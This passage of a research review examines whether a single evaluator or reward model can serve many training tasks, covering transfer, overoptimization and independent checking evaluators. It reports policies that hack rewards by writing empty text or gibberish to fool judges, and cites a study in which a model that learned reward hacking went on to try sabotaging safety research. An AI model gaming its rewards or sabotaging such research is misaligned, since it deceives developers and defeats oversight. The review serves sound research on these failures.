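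The 2025 experiments used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to train the verifier and to grade the trained policies, so the evaluation of the verifier was not independent of its training. However, the model's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the college questions.

These experiments show that one small verifier can cover dozens of subjects, but its training data included samples from both collections. The later version provides better evidence of transfer, because Su and colleagues found that the method also worked with reference answers written by web users and other language models, and that its benefits extended to seven benchmarks outside the training distribution.

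### One verifier for many robot tasks

Robot control is a harder test, because there is no reference answer to compare a movement with. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot repeats best-of-N selection throughout the task. At each decision point, the policy proposes several short sequences of movements, the verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

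The training labels record only whether a whole attempt succeeded. Every moment of a successful attempt counts as good and every moment of a failed one as bad, even though much of each attempt is routine, such as moving an empty gripper through the air. DIVER gives more weight to moments when the choice of movement is likely to matter. It samples 32 candidate movements at each moment and measures how much the policy's internal representations of them vary. If *u* is this variation, the weight is

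w = exp(0.5 × (u − average u) / standard deviation of u)

with the average and standard deviation taken over one attempt. A moment one standard deviation above the average counts about 1.65 times as much as an average moment, and a moment one standard deviation below counts about 0.61 times as much. To check this measure, Park and colleagues replayed 500 moments in a simulator with different movements. The variation had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how much the choice affected the chance of success.

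The table shows success rates for two policies, π0 and π0.5. The "equal weights" verifier learned from the same representations but weighted every moment equally.

| Test | Policy | Policy alone | Equal weights | DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, 10 simulated tasks | π0 | 83.5% | – | 89.3% |
| LIBERO-Long, 10 simulated tasks | π0.5 | 93.5% | – | 97.5% |
| RoboCasa, 18 simulated tasks | π0 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 38.1% |
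| RoboCasa, 18 simulated tasks | π0.5 | 43.1% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| Real robot arm, 4 tasks | π0.5 | 58.3% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

A single verifier served all the tasks within each benchmark. On the real robot, DIVER succeeded in only six more of 96 attempts than equal weights did, but it also did better in simulation. With π0.5, DIVER also beat RoboMeter, a general vision-language reward model, by 54.7% to 50.1% on RoboCasa, and scored movements in about a thousandth of a second, compared with three-quarters of a second for RoboMeter.

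Most of these results concern new attempts at tasks the verifiers had seen in training. In the simulations, Park and colleagues used 30 attempts at each task for training and 20 for testing. They also trained verifiers on one category of RoboCasa task, such as opening and closing things, and tested them on unseen tasks from that category and two others. They report that the verifiers' skill carried over between categories. They left out navigation tasks, where the robot's behaviour is very different.

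DIVER is also limited in which policies it can serve, because it judges movements by reading the policy's internal representations. A verifier trained for π0 can't simply be reused with a policy that has different representations. A developer may therefore need a new verifier for each policy, even if one verifier can handle many tasks.

### Specialist and general judges in search

Search makes it possible to compare specialist and general judges directly, because every judge can score the same documents. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (Chen and Wu, 2026) used 15 retrieval tasks, including question answering, fact checking and financial search. Five embedding models, which turn texts into vectors to find similar ones, each retrieved ten documents per query. The judges then scored and reordered those documents. Rankings were measured by nDCG@10,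 which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Judge | Type | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.84 | – |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | Search specialist | 57.09 | +3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 56.57 | +2.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | General | 55.94 | +2.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | General | 50.52 | −3.32 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | General | 48.97 | −4.87 |

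The specialist beat the best general judge by only 0.52 points, and some of that lead may come from the scoring formats. The specialist returned the probability of "yes", which can separate almost any two documents, while the general judges gave grades from 0 to 5, which often produce ties. The evidence against the two general Qwen models is clearer, because using either one was worse than using no judge, even though Qwen3-8B has twice as many parameters as the specialist.

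Chen and Wu also examined how widely a system can share what it learns from a judge. They left the embedding models unchanged and learned a correction *v* to add to each query's vector *x*:

new query vector = (x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖

Here α controls the strength of the correction, and the division restores the vector's length to 1. They chose *v* so that the similarities between queries and documents came closer to the specialist judge's scores. One correction could serve all 15 tasks, a single task or a single query. The best choice depended on how many judgments were available:

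| Judgments per query, on average | Best scope for a correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All tasks | 1.23 |
| 10 | One task | 6.36 |
| 100 | One query | 8.36 |

A correction learned from 14 tasks improved results on the remaining task, which had no judgments of its own, by 3.09 points on average, so some of the information carried over. But on new queries from familiar tasks, task-specific corrections gained 5.57 points, compared with 4.02 for a shared correction. These corrections aren't evaluators, but developers of evaluators may face the same trade-off, in which sharing helps most when labels are scarce and specialisation becomes more attractive as labels accumulate.

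### When good results on one benchmark hide damage on another

A judge can also mislead a developer by working well in one domain first. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, used two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as verifiers for smaller models that answer questions about images. The training worked as follows:

1. The smaller model writes four answers to a question.
2. The verifier scores each answer without seeing the correct one.
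3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the smaller model on these pairs.

On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, training Qwen3-VL-4B with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier raised accuracy from 0.654 to 0.750 on the 500 training questions and from 0.650 to 0.730 on 300 held-out questions.

Lin then used three learners and both verifiers to apply the same procedure to MMMU, which covers many academic disciplines. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the six combinations. The "gated" version uses a filter described below, and the last row shows the change when responses are chosen using the correct answers.

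| How pairs were made | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, all pairs | +3.52 | −1.42 |
| Verifier, gated pairs | +5.87 | +0.98 |
| Correct answers | +6.67 | +0.80 |

Lin calls the pattern in the first row *silent negative transfer*. Accuracy on the training questions rose in five of the six combinations, so a developer who watched only those questions would think the verifier was helping. The learner had practised on those questions, so they are not a fair test, even though it never saw their correct answers. The developer can detect the loss only by testing on labelled questions kept out of training, and may not have any if they used a verifier because labels are scarce.

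The loss of 1.42 points was small, roughly three of the 200 held-out questions. One combination lost 4.9 points, which accounts for more than half of the total loss, while two others improved slightly. It is clearer that the method failed to help than that it did harm, since the same method had gained 8 points on held-out MathVista questions.

Wrong verdicts explain only part of the difference. Even with pairs based on correct answers, held-out accuracy on MMMU rose by just 0.80 points, so most of what the learners gained on the training questions didn't carry over. Lin separates the two causes by comparing directions in which training can change the learner's weights:

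- *g_V* is the direction that the verifier's pairs produce.
- *g_P* is the direction that correct pairs produce on the training questions.
- *g_Q* is the direction that correct pairs produce on held-out questions.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they oppose each other. The measures are

fidelity F = cos(g_V, g_P)

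transferability T = cos(g_P, g_Q)

If the first pair of directions is 40° apart and the second is 39° apart, then g_V and g_Q can be at most 79° apart. The verifier's pairs must then push the learner at least partly in the right direction for held-out questions. In general, this is guaranteed whenever

arccos F + arccos T < 90°

On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, for a total of about 79°. For one combination on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, for a total of about 140°. Measured directly, the verifier's pairs for that combination pushed slightly the wrong way, with a cosine of −0.13, though the total alone doesn't prove that training will do harm. The guarantee covers only a small step at the start of training. Measuring F and T also requires correct answers, so the method can explain a failure, but developers without labels can't use it to foresee one.

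The proposed remedy, Asymmetric Acceptance Gating, needs no labels. It keeps a pair only if the verifier scores the chosen answer at least 0.9. Suppose the answers in one pair score 0.5 and 0, and those in another score 0.95 and 0.6. A filter that favored large score gaps would prefer the first pair, but the gate keeps only the second, because the verifier rates that pair's chosen answer as much more likely to be correct.

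This matters because the learner, Qwen3-VL-4B, often gets all four answers wrong. It wrote at least one correct answer for only about 58% of the MMMU questions. On the others, even a perfect verifier would have to choose a wrong answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the gate raised the share of pairs with a correct chosen answer from 41% to 64% and cut the share that put a wrong answer above a correct one from 12.0% to 4.6%. At the start of DPO, a reversed pair pushes the learner in exactly the opposite direction from the same pair in the correct order.

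In a broader set of pairs, 52% of the chosen answers were correct. Keeping the 40% of pairs whose answers were chosen most confidently raised this to 87%, while keeping the same number of pairs with the largest gaps lowered it to 47%.

The gated version beat the ungated one on held-out questions in all six combinations and improved on the original learner in five. In the worst combination, accuracy fell from 0.533 to 0.484 without the gate and to 0.510 with it. The gate relies on the verifier being more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, which may not hold in a less familiar domain.

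### The same question under different preferences

The criterion can change even when the subject stays the same. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best answer depends on the style the user asks for. Zhou and Li took prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, language models then wrote a new prompt that made it the best of the four, and paraphrased that prompt twice.

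In one example, a user who asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery should get a short, formal answer, while a user who asks for help explaining the term at a safety workshop for teenagers should get a long, casual one. Unlike the boiling-water question, these prompts show what the user wants, so even a reward model that gives a single score could in principle get every comparison right.

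The benchmark has 1,097 sets of answers and 13,164 prompts. The last column of the table shows how often an evaluator gave the four answers the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Evaluator | How it judges | Correct on pairs | Correct best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | One score per answer | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
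| Qwen3-235B | Rates each answer separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each answer separately | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

Guessing would pick the right answer in 50% of pairs and 25% of sets of four. To pick the best of four, a model must rank it above each of the other three. If the Skywork model's errors were independent, it would get all three comparisons right about 34% of the time. Its actual rate of 49% suggests that its errors cluster on certain prompts, so it may follow some preferences well and miss others almost entirely.

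The last column is a strict test because even swapping the third and fourth answers counts as a change. Qwen3-235B changed its ranking far more often than the Skywork model, though the two chose the best answer about equally often. A developer who tested only one phrasing of each prompt would miss this difference.

The scoring method can matter more than the model. Zhou and Li tested the same general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several scoring methods. It was right on 66.81% of pairs as a generative verifier, 58.23% when it ranked all four answers at once, and only 43.77% when it rated them separately. The last figure is below chance, probably because equal ratings count as errors. A poor result under a new criterion may therefore reflect a poor scoring method as well as a lack of skill.

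These preferences are somewhat artificial. Language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts, and people inspected only a random 20% of the sets. The five style dimensions also leave out preferences that depend on the user's background or culture.

### Error signals that transfer in one direction

The case for a general evaluator assumes that noticing mistakes is largely one skill. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for signs of such a skill inside language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They had Gemma 3 27B answer questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and MNLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They studied only the "neither" items from MNLI, because the model rarely revised its answers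 to the others.

A linear probe was then used to predict the model's "yes" or "no" from the model's internal state just after the answer, before the request to check it. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on MNLI |
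|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The MNLI probe worked well on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe was little better than chance on MNLI, so success in one direction is weak evidence of success in the other. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe picks up a general signal present in both tasks, while the TriviaQA probe relies on features specific to factual questions. Both probes also scored highest on TriviaQA, so its verdicts seem easier to predict.

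The probes predict the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict is often wrong. On TriviaQA, Gemma approved 68% of its incorrect answers. A probe that copied these verdicts perfectly would approve the same mistakes, so an AUROC of 0.934 for predicting the verdicts doesn't mean the probe could serve as an accurate verifier.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's second attempt would be correct. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe trained on MNLI scored 0.862 on MNLI but 0.477 on TriviaQA, and the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.547 on MNLI. Signals of doubt about an answer may be partly general, but signals of whether the model can correct it seem to depend on the task.

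### What helps an evaluator transfer

How much a reference answer helps an evaluator depends on how objective the criterion is. It helps most when the evaluator only has to recognise a match, but it doesn't supply a standard for partial credit. The judges Mao and colleagues tested had reference solutions with marks for each step, yet still gave most students' answers the wrong mark.

The choice of criterion can also make a domain that seems objective difficult to judge. The Skywork model was right on 73.10% of RMGAP's chat pairs but only 65.85% of its reasoning pairs, which come from mathematics and code. Zhou and Li had checked that the answers in the reasoning pairs were correct, so the model had to choose between them by style. They suggest that such answers leave less room for differences in style. A model that is good at finding correct proofs may therefore not recognise which correct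 proof best suits a beginner.

Overlap between the training data and the new task is a better guide to whether an evaluator will transfer than a shared subject label. Su and colleagues' verifier and DIVER were both trained on the kinds of judgments they would have to make. As far as its results show, the search specialist was not trained on the subject of every query, but it was built for the same task, judging relevance. Overlap is still an imperfect guide, because these systems also differ in their base models and output formats.

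Size helps most when the models otherwise work in the same way. When Su and colleagues used untrained verifiers for reinforcement learning in mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter model led to an accuracy of 62.7% and a 7-billion-parameter model to 58.8%. On RMGAP, however, Qwen3-235B scored only 2.96 points higher on pairs than the best method using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In search, a 4-billion-parameter specialist model beat a 30-billion-parameter general model.

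The same Gemini model judged both MathVista and MMMU without a reference answer, so the developer could not have predicted the difference between them from the model's size or from whether it had a reference answer. The developer needed labelled questions from the new domain that were not used in training, and more than 200 of them to measure a change of one or two points reliably.

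## What happens when one model supplies the reward for many tasks?

Held-out questions can show how accurately an evaluator judges answers in a new domain, but not how well it will work as a reward, because training moves the policy towards answers the evaluator overrates.

Suppose an evaluator scores a certain kind of empty answer 1 point higher than ordinary answers, and the policy writes such an answer once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including one. Training usually combines the reward with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. If training reaches the best possible balance, the probability of each answer becomes

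new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.2, empty answers become 148 times as likely relative to ordinary ones, which still leaves them at only 0.15% of the output. With τ = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and nearly every answer is empty. The evaluator's accuracy on the test is the same in both cases.

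### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect in detail, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

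They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each output. For best-of-N selection it is log N − (N − 1)/N. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

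| Samples (N) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy more. Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would slow the score's growth without reversing it.

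*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, also overoptimize, and that their curves follow the same formula as in reinforcement learning. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a gap in the original results, which had no clear formula for the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

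σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit the proxy instead.

The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fit far better than steady growth with M, which explained 57.1%. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

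The formula also suggests how much a shared evaluator could gain from pooling data. Suppose ten domains have 30,000 comparisons each. If all 300,000 are equally useful in every domain (p = 1), pooling raises the data limit by about 10% over a specialist's. If comparisons from one domain are useless in the others, p is a tenth as large for the pooled data, and the limit stays the same. Aouad and colleagues didn't compare pooled with separate reward models, so this is only an implication of their theory.

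### How sharing changes the risk

The main objection to a shared evaluator is that exploiting one flaw can earn reward in every task it scores. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and any evaluator has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that ruins training. With one shared evaluator, there is a 10% chance that all ten tasks fail together. With ten separate evaluators and independent flaws, there is a 65% chance that at least one task fails but almost no chance that they all do. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

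The policy is also more likely to find an exploit that works in every task. If such an exploit appears once in 100,000 outputs and training samples 10,000 outputs per task, the policy has about a 10% chance of producing it in any single task and a 63% chance of producing it at least once across ten tasks. After the policy finds it in one task, a shared evaluator would reward it in all ten.

Supporters of a shared model can reply that the 10% isn't fixed, because an evaluator trained on many kinds of answers may have fewer flaws than a narrow one, and the developer has one model to test and repair instead of ten. The flaws of separate models may also overlap, so ten models may give less protection than calculated.

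### Judges that accept answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed because of a flaw in the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of generic introductory text, which the judge kept marking correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

The researchers then gave various judges ten responses with no content, some of them only punctuation, on questions from five datasets. The table shows the average percentage that each judge accepted as correct. The last two rows show verifiers built from Qwen2.5-7B.

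| Judge | Many subjects | General reasoning | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (high-school problems) | AIME (competition problems) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
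| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Two of these judges would have rewarded empty answers in every domain. Testing a judge in only one domain can miss this flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet looked safe on a set of questions from many subjects but accepted more than a quarter of the empty answers to competition problems. Judges from different companies have the flaw, so a developer could use a different general model for each task and still have it in several of them. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may differ.

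The verifier from Su and colleagues, which covers dozens of subjects, supports the case for broad training. It accepted 1.1% of the empty answers, while its base model accepted 12.6%. Qwen2.5-72B, which labeled the verifier's training data, accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. Perhaps few of the training answers were empty, so these labels seldom contained this error.

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 examples to the same training set. Each example contained only the first sentence of a model-written solution and was labelled incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared among them, yet the average false-positive rate fell to 0.1%. The verifier's agreement with human judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, close to the 0.91 of Su and colleagues' verifier. One fix worked on all five datasets, whereas a developer with five verifiers might have to make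 it five times. But the fix covers only one family of exploits, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether training a separate verifier for each dataset would have produced fewer flaws.

Changes to the prompt were less dependable. Removing the question and leaving only the response and the reference answer cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many of those responses can't be judged without the question. Asking the model to reason first and taking a vote over five attempts cut the rate on the many-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it to 95.5% on GSM8K. A single prompt may therefore not protect a shared judge on all its tasks.

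### Rules, models and a fine-tuned verifier

A fixed program that compares answers with a reference doesn't accept empty text, but it can reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. This problem grew as policies became stronger. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters more when answers are harder to check.

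Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a program check each answer first and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck those the program rejected. Fine-tuning that model as a verifier raised its precision on the rejected answers (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. The researchers then used each version of the model, original and fine-tuned, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

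| Source of reward | Policy's best average on six benchmarks | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 | No |
| Program and untrained model | 57.3 | No |
| Program and fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Yes |

The verifier that did better on the static test worked less well for training. After about 450 training steps, its rewards surged while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell steeply, because the policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Reward hacking also occurred on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions. Each dataset had its own policy, so these runs don't show how quickly an exploit would spread across tasks in a single policy trained on several.

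They also tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of misleading answer. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the trained verifiers used a different prompt, which included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question reduces false positives, so the prompt may account for part of the rise.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers Zhao and colleagues tested but only 1.2% of the misleading ones Huang and colleagues tested. The prompt may also help explain this difference. The questions and exploits differed too, so both figures depend on the test as well as the model.

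Some evidence suggests that narrow training leaves more flaws. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of the same general model specialised in mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the misleading answers. But its developers specialised it in solving problems rather than judging answers, and the most robust verifiers in the study were also specialists. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the misleading answers in each of six representative categories. When it supplied the reward in training, the gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer is more likely to influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning.

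So the format of the judgment seems to matter at least as much as the breadth of training. Liu and colleagues say that step-level verifiers often select answers well but can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning because their rewards are noisier. Huang and colleagues compared verifiers with different base models, data and formats, but they didn't compare a shared verifier with separate ones.

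### Separate models with the same errors

Whether separate reward models offer protection depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, a majority will overrate a given bad answer about 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same errors, a majority will overrate it 10% of the time.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by training 25 reward models for each of three tasks. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five resulting models five times. On ordinary test data, the 25 models for each task had almost the same accuracy. For example, medium-sized models averaged 69.3% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

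The models disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation favoured. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely and overrated each other's choices. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model therefore shared some of their errors.

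Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an *ensemble*. One method was to take the average or median score. Another was to subtract the standard deviation from the average, so that disagreement between the models lowered the reward. Scores must be on a common scale before they can be combined, so the researchers added the penalty that pulls each pair's average score towards zero. Ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models, and ensembles whose models differed in pretraining did best.

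No ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long. Chat policies overused stock formats. All five ensemble members rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't help. Members have even more in common in ensembles that save compute by having several scoring layers share one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews these designs and cites evidence that members with their own adapters resist reward hacking better than members that differ only in the final layer.

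These experiments cast doubt on the assumption that specialists would have independent flaws, especially if a developer fine-tunes them all from the same language model. But all the members of an ensemble learned the same task, so the experiments don't show how one reward model for three tasks would compare with three specialists.

### Several criteria on one network

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their reward model, SMORM, has one network with two outputs. One gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The other rates attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and learns from numerical ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

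loss = Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs + squared error on the ratings

SMORM trains the shared weights with both losses, whereas ArmoRM keeps its network frozen. The researchers expected the ratings to make the network sensitive to differences in quality that preference labels don't capture, which would make it harder for a policy to raise its score through one superficial feature.

SMORM's baseline combined the scores of two reward models trained separately, one on pairs and one on ratings. All three models started from the same 2-billion-parameter model. The prompts for selection and policy training came from a different dataset from the one used to train the reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores.

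The separate pair of models resisted reward hacking in reinforcement learning better than two earlier methods. But in best-of-N selection with up to 405 candidates, it did worse than a single model trained only on preference pairs, because the model trained on ratings had little data and made the combined score worse. SMORM had higher gold scores than every alternative in both settings. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute ratings.

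This result favours sharing, but the two outputs were never in serious conflict. Both measured the quality of the same kind of answer, so the experiment says little about combining a mathematics verifier with a chat reward model. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, once training has converged,

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

for some constants c and ε. The proof assumes that overall preference and the combined attribute ratings aren't negatively correlated. If they are barely correlated, c is close to zero and the guarantee is nearly empty. An average can also hide a conflict. An answer with 5 for correctness and 1 for brevity has the same average as one with 3 for each, so the guarantee wouldn't prevent a policy from giving up one criterion for another.

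### Exploiting a rubric or its judge

Rubric-based training usually shares one part of the evaluator and varies another. The same judge scores every answer, but each prompt can have its own rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A policy can exploit this reward by misleading the judge about a criterion, or by meeting every criterion with an answer that is poor in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

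*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates verifier errors from gaps in the rubrics. In one experiment on medical questions, a strong verifier supplied the reward, which reduced errors on individual criteria. Three frontier models then compared the trained policy with the original. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Both sets of judges came from the same group of models, so the reversal suggests that the rubrics had gaps. It is probably too large to be noise, although judges without a rubric have biases of their own.

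A bias in the judge can raise the reward on every prompt, regardless of the rubric, whereas a gap in one rubric affects only the prompts that use it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment where they give a judge a known bias. This lets them see when the policy begins to exploit the bias and compare how easily policies discover and exploit different biases. They also tried using an AI agent to detect the start of reward hacking from training logs.

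The proposed remedies target different parts of the evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training starts. Dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks, and repairing a rubric doesn't correct a biased judge, so a developer may need more than one remedy. If one model writes all the rubrics, it could omit the same thing from each of them. None of these results compares a shared judge with separate judges.

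### A habit of exploiting rewards

Exploits can also spread between tasks whose evaluators share no flaw. A policy that learns to pass programming tests without solving the problem may then look for shortcuts in writing tasks, where a different evaluator supplies the reward. In that case the policy has learned a general habit, and using separate evaluators wouldn't remove it.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited rewards in new settings too. They had learned by imitating written examples, and no evaluator supplied a reward during training, so a flaw in a shared evaluator can't explain why the reward hacking spread.

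In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to exploit rewards, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to exploit these environments, and it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing the programming tasks, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the exploits continued.

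Neither study compared shared with separate evaluators, but their results suggest that a weak reward in one task can cause problems in other tasks, even if those have excellent evaluators. A developer who uses a separate evaluator for each task therefore can't assume that a failure in one will affect only its own task, which weakens the main argument for separating them.

### An evaluator kept out of training

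Sharing an evaluator across training tasks is less risky if a second evaluator, which never supplies a reward, checks the results. Training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting the second evaluator's errors, so a widening gap between the two scores is a warning that the policy may be exploiting the first evaluator's. Huang and colleagues discovered their failure by having a second evaluator, GPT-4o, judge 1,000 answers at each checkpoint.

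*Rubric Dropout* tests the policy every 20 training steps on questions from outside the training distribution. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers. The researchers track the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. They also track the reward on the training tasks, because a remedy could seem to prevent reward hacking simply by slowing learning.

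The second evaluator has to be independent of the first, and training it on separate preference data may not be enough. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one for training and the other for measurement. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so this check may have understated the problem. They evaluated their own policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with a judge from another model family that was not trained on that data.

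The second evaluator gradually becomes less independent as it is used to make decisions. If a developer saves 100 versions of a policy and releases the one the evaluator scores highest, that is best-of-100 selection, and the evaluator's errors can affect the result. The optimization pressure is much weaker than in training, but a final comparison still needs new questions and preferably a third judge or human graders.

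A single broad evaluator can monitor all the tasks, whether the rewards come from a shared model or from specialists. When it disagrees with the model that supplies the reward, either could be wrong, so people need to label a sample of the disputed answers before the developer decides which model to repair.
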